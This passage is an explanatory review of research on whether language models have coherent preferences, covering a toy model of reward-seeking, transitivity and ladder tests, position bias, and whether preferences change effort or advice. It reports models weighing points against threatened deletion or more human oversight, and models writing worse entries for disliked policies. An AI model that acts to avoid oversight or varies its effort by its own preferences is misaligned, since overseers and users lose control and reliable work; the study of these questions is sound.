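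A toy model makes the argument more precise. Suppose that in each environment, an agent either reasons about how to get reward, with probability *p*, or relies on habits specific to that environment. Its average reward is

R = ps + (1 − p)k

where *s* is its average reward when it reasons about reward and *k* is its average reward when it relies on habits. Suppose that training follows the slope of R, and that we measure *p* and *k* in log-odds, the usual scale for probabilities in such models. The push on each is then:

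push on p = p(1 − p)(s − k)

push on k = (1 − p)k(1 − k)

Suppose the agent reasons about reward in only 1% of attempts, *s* is 0.6, and *k* is 0.3. The push to improve the habits is then about 0.208, 70 times as strong as the push towards reasoning about reward, which is about 0.003. In a single environment, the habits will probably catch up before reasoning about reward becomes common, and after that such reasoning has no advantage.

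Now suppose the agent trains in many environments. If reasoning about reward carries over perfectly from one to another, the pushes towards it add up. If habits don't carry over at all, the push towards each habit stays the same. With 70 environments, the push towards reasoning about reward starts out equal to the push towards each habit. If the agent initially reasons about reward in only 0.1% of attempts, it takes about 700 environments for the two to start out equal. So diverse training favours general motivations, but the training must be more diverse if those motivations are rare at first.

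The result depends on two assumptions: that the general approach earns more reward at first, and that it carries over better than habits do. If habits carried over equally well, both pushes would grow with the number of environments, and diversity would not affect which was stronger. The model also treats the two approaches as separate, although an agent that reasons about reward still needs the local skills to earn it. The figure of 70 is not an estimate for real training.

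Generality is also different from coherence. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many environments but isn't a preference. The argument does support the claim that an agent trained on varied tasks will tend to want similar things in all of them, which makes conflicts between contexts less likely. That coherence would be selected for because it improves performance on tasks the agent hasn't seen before.

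Mallen thinks training may well not be varied enough to require coherent preferences. A developer might use thousands of tasks but only a handful of ways to score them, and an agent could then earn the maximum score with a separate motivation for each scoring method.

### What performance requires

To perform well, an agent seems to need coherent preferences among outcomes that its task scores differently, in the choices it actually faces. If those preferences are cyclic or incomplete, it will sometimes choose a lower-scoring outcome. It must also follow through on its plans, but it can do this by remembering its earlier choices, without ranking everything it might have chosen.

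A filter that averages scores favours independence too. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, at the same odds, changes both averages but not which is higher. So an agent that reverses its choice after the mixing picks the gamble with the lower average in one of the two choices, unless the averages are equal. A filter with a pass mark can favour a gamble with a lower average. If the pass mark is 90, an agent that always scores 80 will never pass, while one that scores 100 half the time and 0 otherwise will pass half the time.

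Continuity matters much less. Suppose an agent will pay a cent to avoid even the smallest risk of losing $100. That is a fair price for avoiding a risk of one in 10,000. If the risk is one in a million, the agent overpays by 0.99 cents, which would barely lower its score.

An agent can perform well despite having preferential gaps between outcomes with equal scores, or conflicting preferences in contexts that never occur together. How much incoherence this allows depends on the selection process. Mallen expects competitive pressure to make AI systems coherent across the situations they encounter in training, testing and use, but not in general. Users bring tasks that developers never thought of, and may combine contexts that were separate in training. An inconsistency that did not hurt a model's performance in training could therefore still drive customers away.

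## Are more capable language models more coherent?

If incoherence wastes effort, models that do well at their tasks might also have more consistent preferences. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by offering language models many pairs of options and checking whether their choices are consistent. More capable models tend to produce fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But they don't reliably do better on other tests of coherence, and some of the improvement comes from no longer choosing options because of where they appear in the question, a habit that has little to do with preferences.

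### Fewer cycles in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They drew the pairs from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented the pairs in both orders and usually asked each question ten times to estimate how often a model would choose one outcome over the other. The ranking they inferred from these answers is the model's *elicited preferences*.

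To infer the ranking, they assumed that the value a model puts on an outcome varies from one occasion to the next. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50%. If they differ by as much as the square root below the line, it is 84%. The researchers found the averages and variances that best fitted the answers, and used them to predict other choices that they had held back.

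The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models were also more decisive, which the researchers treat as a sign of completeness, and their pairwise choices among three random outcomes were less likely to form a cycle. The chance of a cycle was below 1% in the largest models. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as expected utility theory requires. For example, the utility they assigned to a 50% chance of $100 was closer to the average of their utilities for $100 and nothing.

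Cycles can become less common because a model is more decisive, even if its ranking is no more consistent. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. If we take one answer for each pair, the chance of a cycle is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 22%. For another model with the same ranking but figures of 95%, 95% and 99%, the chance is about 1%.

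The evidence for completeness is weaker. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference. They support this by showing that held-out choices are easier to predict after averaging over the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split.

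But a gap in the model's preferences could produce the same answers as indifference. To tell them apart, we would have to improve one option slightly, as with the extra dollar added to the egg or the album. If GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, it should take $3,100 over the car in both orders. A jump to $10,000 is too big to distinguish indifference from a gap.

### Making models do what they choose

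The choices in this experiment, such as between a kayak and a horse, were hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks, and each model then had to start on the task it picked.

In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between different kinds of questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions of nine kinds from Quora, including requests for explanations, relationship advice and ethical judgements, and added 20 of their own. In another experiment, the models made 720 choices between tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic work assignments from 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers cut off the answers to these assignments after 300 tokens (words or parts of words), but the models weren't told this before they chose.

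Wang and colleagues measured incoherence as the share of triples that formed a cycle. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which scores ranged from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (r = −0.67), with capability statistically accounting for about 45% of the variation between models. The researchers repeated the calculation with six other measures, including other test scores and the models' release dates, and found correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. For the occupational tasks, the correlations were between −0.41 and −0.63.

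However, many of the models had a strong *position bias*, a tendency to choose whichever option is in a particular place. This alone can create cycles. The researchers randomised which task came first, so if a model always picked the first one, its recorded choices between tasks would be random, and 25% of triples would form cycles. The bias was most extreme in Llama 3.3 70B on the occupational tasks, where the odds of it choosing the first of two equally preferred tasks were 257 to 1.

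When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation on questions weakened to −0.60 (p = 0.02, 14 models), and a rank-based version of the test was no longer significant. On the occupational tasks the correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.42, 13 models), which could easily be chance. With so few models, though, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is wide, from about −0.70 to 0.35 by my calculation.

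Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a model with intransitive choices is incoherent whatever the reason. This is a fair point if we are worried about exploitation, since a dishonest dealer could get a position-biased model to buy something by mentioning it first. But a habit of picking the first task is irrelevant if we want to know whether capable models have better-ordered preferences between tasks.

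The trend with capability may partly be an effect of reasoning. Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer had much less position bias. On the occupational tasks, a model with their average bias would pick its favoured position about 64% of the time when it liked both tasks equally, compared with 92% for models that answered immediately. The six least capable models in the sample all answered immediately, while six of the seven most capable could reason first.

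### Preferences that training doesn't obviously explain

The same experiments revealed some odd preferences. In one, a model could choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. Some tasks were tedious, like this one or alphabetizing words, and others were creative, like writing crossword clues or metaphors. When output length was the same, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. It was stronger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine that always reasoned. Among the nine that never did, the correlation was 0.58 and not significant.

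Models also liked questions that invited the kind of writing they produce when they can write about anything. The researchers had collected such writing, most of it contemplative, and come up with questions that might have prompted it. Nearly every model preferred these questions to any kind that people had really asked. Models avoided real estate work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

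Wang and colleagues find it hard to explain these preferences by what companies reward. Customers want AI to do their tedious work, so companies have no obvious reason to train models to avoid it. If training doesn't reward tedium aversion, yet the aversion grows with capability, it may be a hitchhiking trait. Coherence could have spread the same way.

But training might reward tedium aversion indirectly. Each extra temperature to convert is another chance to make a mistake, whereas an extra metaphor can't be wrong in the same way, so a model trained to avoid errors might learn to prefer short lists of conversions. The preference might also come from pretraining, since people often complain about tedious work in writing. The researchers couldn't test this because they didn't have the models from before later training.

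### Coherence on a ladder

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that earlier tests were demanding enough. A utility function that fits one fixed set of choices may not predict what the model will choose when the options change slightly. So they took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' study and made each one gradually better or worse.

For example, a *ladder* might have seven steps, from receiving a very poor electricity generator to receiving an excellent one. Suppose a model prefers an average generator to a horse, and a good generator to an average one. It should then prefer the good generator to the horse. If it prefers the horse to the good generator, its preferences form a cycle.

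The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the ladders, revised some by hand, and kept the 100 that passed a series of checks by another model. They then compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed outcomes, asking ten times in each order. This produced 3,000 curves for each model, each showing how often the model chose the seven steps over one of the fixed outcomes:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

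A curve passes if it never falls, as in this formula. The model's score for *strict monotonicity* is the percentage of curves that pass. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
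| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | Not available |

Coherence did not rise steadily with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher on coherence than the full-sized GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored about as well as GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

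Reasoning made more difference than size in the GPT-5.4 family. With reasoning, even Nano scored higher than the full-sized model without it. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron only slightly, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher, better step 97% of the time on average. They made errors when comparing the steps with something else.

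Strict monotonicity is a harsh measure, because one reversal fails a whole curve. The average score was 59.5%, which would mean that about 8% of steps went the wrong way if reversals were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps up the ladder. Each curve depends on 140 answers, and changing one can make it fail. Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely each curve followed a steady trend. The fit was very good (an average R² of 0.93), so most failures were small dips in a curve that otherwise moved in one direction.

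The measure is also lenient because a flat curve passes. If a model always chose the horse, however good the generator, all seven figures would be zero and the curve would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study, but its average curves were notably flat, and fewer of its curves had a statistically significant trend than any other model's. Some of its apparent coherence may reflect only insensitivity to the steps.

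The researchers also found large differences between topics. Models without reasoning averaged 68% on life and species but only 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion. The researchers suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. This is plausible, but there were only three ladders about personal freedom and one about religion, so the wording of a few sentences could explain the low scores.

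### Trading points for penalties

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models respond to how much is at stake. A model played a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt told it to maximise its points, but also that choosing 3 would have a bad consequence, such as a cut in its computing power, more human oversight, or deletion. The severity ranged from 0 to 10. In another version, the prompt offered the model free time as a reward for choosing 2. The researchers did not carry out any of the consequences or rewards.

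The researchers tested eight models on six kinds of consequence, with 50 attempts at each severity. They counted a model as meaningfully coherent if its behaviour changed substantially as severity rose, either smoothly or in one sharp switch. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence met this standard. In another 17, severity had a weaker or more erratic effect, and in 26 there was no trade-off. The clearest case was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gradually stopped taking the three points as the restrictions on its abilities became more severe.

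The trade-offs showed no simple trend with capability here either. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed at least a weak trade-off in all six categories, while its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, showed none. But GPT-4o showed at least a weak trade-off in all six, while the more advanced GPT-5 showed one in only three.

Mikaelson and colleagues treat the rarity of trade-offs as evidence that the models lack unified preferences. But an agent that cares only about points would choose 3 every time, and its preferences could be coherent. Claude 3 Opus behaved almost exactly like this when the consequences were bad, which put it in the "no trade-off" group. It may have been following the instruction to maximise points. The experiment shows which threats affect a model's choices better than it shows whether the model's preferences are consistent.

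### Later tests of transitivity

Two groups have since found highly transitive choices, though in narrower sets of options. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the utility fitting with seven newer models and outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the choices passed checks for transitivity. Size made little difference, with the small Qwen3.5-9B averaging 93.6% and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 averaging 93.4%. Any benefit of scale may level off once a model is capable enough, at least on this test.

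*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments that differed only in expected return and risk. The models' rankings were almost perfectly consistent, and they rejected any investment that was worse in both respects. The order of the options still affected how strongly they preferred one investment to another, but it changed their choices only when they were close to indifferent. That fits GPT-4o's behaviour with the car and the $3,000.

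*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers asked seven models with downloadable weights which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They tested whether the inconsistencies could be random noise around a single ranking. If they were, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Violations of this rule were too large to be noise in nearly every case. They remained significant for every model and task when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed, so position bias can't be the whole explanation.

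This doesn't quite refute the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used. The rule holds if every option is equally noisy, but their model allows the utilities of some outcomes to vary more than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and A and B hardly vary, while C has a standard deviation of 3. Under their model, A is almost always preferred to B, but is preferred to C only 75% of the time. This breaks the rule even though there is just one ranking.

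But unequal noise can't explain true cycles, which Chawla and colleagues also found. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Their explanation is that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions. The combined choices can then form a cycle, just as the votes of three consistent directors can. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. But some models also seemed to need several rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order. At least in that case, the rankings look more like different ways of guessing than different sets of values.

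### Inconsistent errors

Another study is easily confused with these because it also reports that some models are "incoherent". Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way on each attempt. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

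error-incoherence = variance / error

For example, suppose that the correct answer to a sum is 10, and that we measure error by the average squared distance from it.

| The model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 12 or 14, equally often | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 9 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 9 or 11, equally often | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

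The last model is much more accurate than the first, but its errors are entirely inconsistent. A model can therefore get better at a task while becoming more error-incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to software repairs and to questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions take longer. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still more error-incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

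This is compatible with the benefit of reasoning that Ajayi and colleagues found, because they compared models with and without reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared long and short reasoning. An attempt may also run long because the model's reasoning is already confused. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

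The effect of size depended on how hard the task was. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less error-incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made smaller errors on the hardest questions too, but their bias fell faster than their variance. For example, if bias² falls from 6 to 2 and variance from 4 to 3, the total error halves, but error-incoherence rises from 40% to 60%.

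None of this measures preferences. Error-incoherence can be measured only on questions with a correct answer, and there is no correct answer to whether a model should prefer a kayak to a horse. An agent that wanted only to get its sums right could have coherent preferences and still answer the same sum with 9 one time and 11 the next. An agent with circular preferences among three brands of jam might also answer every science question correctly, and so show no error-incoherence.

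### Why the studies disagree

The studies of preferences reach different conclusions largely because they define coherence differently. To see how much this matters, we can imagine three simple models: one that always picks the first option, one that tosses a coin, and one with a single strict ranking that agrees with the ladders and puts points above everything else.

| Study | Always picks the first option | Tosses a coin | Has one strict ranking |
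|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Counts as indifferent | Counts as indifferent | No cycles |
| Wang and colleagues | Cycles in about 25% of triples | Cycles in about 25% of triples | No cycles |
| Ajayi and colleagues | All curves pass | Under 1% of curves pass | All curves pass |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | No trade-off | No trade-off | No trade-off |

A model with complete position bias, which chooses only by the order of the options, gets the worst realistic score for cycles when each pair is tested with a single recorded choice, as Wang and colleagues did. The same model gets a perfect score for monotonicity in Ajayi and colleagues' test. They asked about each pair equally often in both orders, so the model would choose every step of a ladder exactly half the time. If position bias declines as models become more capable, the decline will make capable models look more coherent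 on the cycle test and less coherent on the monotonicity test.

The results also depend on which options are compared. Most of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used differ greatly from each other, and even a coarse ranking would put an asteroid strike below a kayak. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together, so small inconsistencies are more likely to affect the result. A model might therefore have very few cycles among random outcomes and still fail a large share of the ladder curves.

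The samples differ too. Mazeika and colleagues included some very small and old models, such as Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters and Llama 2. Most of the models Ajayi and colleagues tested were much more capable. If coherence improves quickly at first and then levels off, the first study would show a strong trend and the second might show none. Zhou and Ackerman's results are consistent with this pattern.

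I think the evidence suggests that very weak models often choose inconsistently between quite different things, and that better models do this much less. Among recent models, whether a model reasons before answering and how close the options are seem to affect consistency at least as much as general capability does.

### What a correlation could tell us

A strong correlation between capability and coherence wouldn't show that coherence is selected for, since general capability could cause both coherent choices and high scores. This would be true even if later studies removed position bias and used the same measure.

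Position bias is an example of how this might happen. Developers often test models with multiple-choice questions, and a model that always answers "A" will do badly on them. Training the model on these questions, or choosing checkpoints by their results, would tend to remove the habit. The model would then also produce fewer cycles when asked which tasks it preferred, even if it liked each task exactly as much as before. Its measured coherence would have improved as a side effect of selection for correct answers.

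The models in these studies also differ in many ways besides capability. In Wang and colleagues' data, cycles on the questions correlated about as closely with a model's release date (r = −0.69) as with its score on the Intelligence Index. Newer models have different training data, more reinforcement learning and more practice at reasoning. Almost anything that has increased over the past few years would show a similar correlation with coherence.

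These 20 models are finished products from ten companies. They were not candidates in a single selection process, as checkpoints from one training run are.

Comparing one model before and after part of its training avoids some of these problems. Ajayi and colleagues tested GLM-4.5 after pretraining alone, and only 10.1% of its curves passed. After further training, 79.5% passed without reasoning. Different scoring may explain some of this increase, because the researchers scored the pretrained model by the probabilities it gave to each answer, which can reveal dips too small to show up in 20 forced choices. The pretrained model's curves also followed a steady trend slightly more closely (an R² of 0.964 against 0.957). Even if coherence did rise during the further training, that doesn't show that any reward depended on it.

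There is also some evidence for an implicit prior. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have utilities more similar to one another's, and suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. Some of their coherence may also come from that text, although similar preferences aren't necessarily coherent.

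## Do a model's measured preferences affect the work that is rewarded?

A filter that scores the quality of work can select for a preference only if the preference changes that quality. Suppose a model would rather save pandas than cockroaches, but writes equally good essays whichever animal benefits. A filter that scores only the essays will give it the same scores as an otherwise identical model with the opposite preference.

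A preference could change the score by making the model work harder when something it prefers is at stake, or by changing what the model chooses or recommends, if the score depends on that. But neither effect would show that coherence is useful, because coherence is a property of the whole set of preferences. Suppose a model recommends the Red Cross over Oxfam, Oxfam over Unicef, and Unicef over the Red Cross. If three people each rate one of these recommendations, none of them can notice the cycle, and it need not lower the model's score.

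### Working harder for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' measured preferences affect their effort. The seven models, which included GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, had highly consistent elicited preferences. Their rankings also made sense in detail. For example, the models almost always preferred saving more animals of a given species to saving fewer.

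Each model then did four kinds of writing: persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The prompt had two versions, which differed only in whether the outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. For example, a model might write about bike lanes once to save 60 giant pandas and once to save a single cockroach.

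A panel of three other models compared the two entries without knowing what was at stake, and could declare a tie. Excluding ties, the entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

This would mean little if the models couldn't write any better or the judges couldn't recognize better writing, so Zhou and Ackerman tried other changes to the prompt.

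| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome or funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Request for maximum effort or no such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

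The request for effort, which included the instruction to produce "the strongest essay you are capable of", improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. For example, incident reports became about 66 words longer, and essays had deeper arguments. The models were promised money for the children's hospital both with and without the request, so they could do better work than they did for that promise alone. The second row of the table shows that preferred outcomes did not improve the work over the same promise.

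Larger gaps in utility did not reliably lead to more wins, which suggests that weak preferences don't explain the result. The preferred side did win 57.3% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's post about the study, traces this to political policies, where models seem to have written worse entries for policies they disliked. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference.

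When the outcomes were harmful, such as research into bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups, some models refused to take part. Even after the researchers removed the refusals, the remaining entries were worse than entries with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman distinguish this aversion, which developers probably trained into the models, from preferences that nobody intended, but a trained aversion can still affect effort. In three of the four sets of outcomes, even the bottom third consisted of lives saved, so the main experiment mostly compared good outcomes with less good ones. It supports the claim that models don't try harder for good outcomes more strongly than the claim that they never do worse work for bad ones.

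The experiment could also have missed a small effect. The judges declared a tie in 54% of the 8,400 pairs. If the preferred side's true win rate in the remaining pairs were 53.6%, the top of the interval, it would win about 25 of every 100 pairs overall and lose 21. A filter that made enough comparisons could respond to such an advantage, but only if its tasks came with promised outcomes such as saving pandas, and ordinary coding exercises don't.

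*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similarly weak effects on performance. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, tested five leading models that they do not name. They first measured each model's preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, using all 2,556 pairs. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers told the model in each prompt that the user was in a competition and would donate any winnings to one of the 72 recipients.

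Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient. A third tended to be less accurate, and the other two showed no clear relationship. The effects were small even where they were statistically significant. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools such as web search. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of problems for AI assistants, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. But this part of the study was probably too small to detect an effect the size of the one on reading questions. The researchers compared each model's five favourite recipients with its five least preferred, and the model attempted each of 53 GAIA tasks and 16 Cybench tasks five times per recipient. If the models succeeded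 about half the time, the standard error of the difference would be at least 1.9 percentage points for GAIA and 3.5 for Cybench.

One explanation Slama and colleagues suggest is that training models to be helpful teaches them to do well whoever benefits. Selection for high scores could produce this result. Suppose one model scores 80 when it likes the outcome and 70 when it doesn't, while another always scores 80. On an even mix of tasks, the first averages 75 and the second 80, so selection would favour the second, whose effort doesn't depend on its preferences. Preferences may therefore have affected effort earlier in training, even if they don't in the finished model.

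Results on tasks with checkable answers fit this explanation. According to Ackerman's post, a strong request for effort did not raise scores on GPQA, AIME 2024 or LiveCodeBench, which test science, mathematics and coding, apparently because the models do their best on such questions by default. Preferred outcomes didn't help with coding either. The models solved 57.7% of LiveCodeBench problems with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a dispreferred one, and 57.3% with none. We can learn less from this than from the writing experiment, because even asking for more effort didn't help here.

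### Was it a fair test of motivation?

One reader of Ackerman's post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes did change the entries, even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they also seemed to believe the scenario much more often than they doubted it. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because a mention of bioweapons might put a model off even if it thought the competition was fake.

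Another reader proposed a more realistic prompt, in which a student asks for help with a class that will lead to a career saving pandas, but added that this might measure how much the model values one more conservationist rather than how much it values pandas. Ackerman agreed that it is hard to make a task realistic without hinting at what the experimenters want.

Someone else asked how people behave in similar situations. Zhou and Ackerman had no budget for a human comparison, though Ackerman thinks their conclusion stands without one. But if people also wrote equally good essays for 60 pandas and for one cockroach, we could hardly conclude from this result that the models lack the kind of desires people have.

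A commenter also pointed to a study with apparently opposite results. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate their motivation to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models tended to choose tasks they had rated highly, and did better work on them. The average correlation between these ratings and the scores another model gave the work was 0.33.

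Ackerman replied that this compares different tasks, whereas the competition kept the task the same and changed only the stakes. A model that says it is motivated may also just be predicting that it will do well. The data from Nahum and colleagues support this reply. Motivation correlated at about 0.8 with a factor that combined confidence in mastering the task with a lack of fear. Some tasks, such as counting to a billion, were practically impossible, so a model would do badly at them however motivated it was.

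Nahum and colleagues also kept the task the same and changed the introduction. Models did worse work after reading that their effort would make no difference and that there was no point in trying hard. But telling a model this is close to telling it not to try, so this introduction resembles Zhou and Ackerman's request for effort more than an offer of something the model prefers. Promises of rewards had mixed effects.

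### Advice and choices

Preferences had a much clearer effect on the models' advice. Slama and colleagues asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The recommendations followed the models' own preferences almost exactly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

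The prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to apply their own preferences. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are also very similar questions, so we would expect similar answers. Still, training could select for a preference through such advice. If raters happened to like the same charities as the model, its preference would earn it higher ratings.

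Slama and colleagues measured correlations, but there is also experimental evidence that a model's internal activity controls its choices between tasks. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern of activity linked to preference in Gemma, an open model from Google. The researchers strengthened this pattern where the model read about one task and weakened it where it read about the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% when they strongly discouraged it in this way to 99% when they strongly encouraged it. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect. The experiment tested only which task Gemma chose, so it doesn't show that Gemma would do the chosen task any better.

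Some work consists largely of making choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. If *p* is the model's estimate of the chance that the patient is ill, the expected costs are:

diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: p × cost of a missed illness

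defer: cost of deferring

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness, and 0.5 for deferring. If the chance of illness is 20%, the average penalty is 0.8 for diagnosing it, 1 for ruling it out, and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer.

The researchers asked each model for its estimate of *p* in a separate conversation, and calculated which costs best fitted its decisions. They also asked the model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs gave the decision the model made.

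| Model | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs it reported in general |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% |

The fitted costs described the decisions better than the reported costs did, but the researchers seem to have fitted them to those same decisions, which gave them an advantage. Some models also deferred almost every time in certain settings. A near-zero cost of deferring describes this behaviour well, but we learn little from it about how the model weighs false alarms against missed illnesses.

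Yamin and colleagues also told the models to use a particular set of costs, and used the fitted costs to predict how much this should improve the models' decisions by that standard. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56, so the fitted costs helped predict the effect of an instruction, although the models often followed it only partly and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

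Preferences like these can easily affect a score, even if models don't work harder for anything. If a filter penalised missed illnesses five times as heavily as false alarms, it would favour models that weighed the two errors at roughly the same ratio.

But the preferences researchers measure in one kind of task may differ from those that matter in another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 15 short tests, such as dividing money with someone else or giving some to an environmental cause. The models also played three games in which their own interests could conflict with those of a partner or the environment.

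In one of the games, each player gets ten tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. Suppose each token you contribute earns you 0.4 tokens and your partner 0.8. If you contribute all ten, you get four and your partner gets eight. An agent that cared equally about both players would contribute them all, because the total of 12 is more than the ten it could keep, while an agent that cared only about itself would keep them.

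To compare the tests with the games, the researchers described both with the same utility function. Leaving out a constant that sets the scale, it is:

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. *m*, *q* and *e* are the model's weights on money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's earnings. In the tests, *a* was about one half for all three models, but in the games it was close to zero, and the models also gave the environment less weight.

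This difference affected what the models did. In every game, they earned more for themselves in the final round than the tests had predicted. Poor planning can't fully explain this, because the final round left nothing to plan for. Slama and colleagues could predict advice from stated preferences because the two questions were so similar, whereas playing a game is quite different from dividing money in a test.

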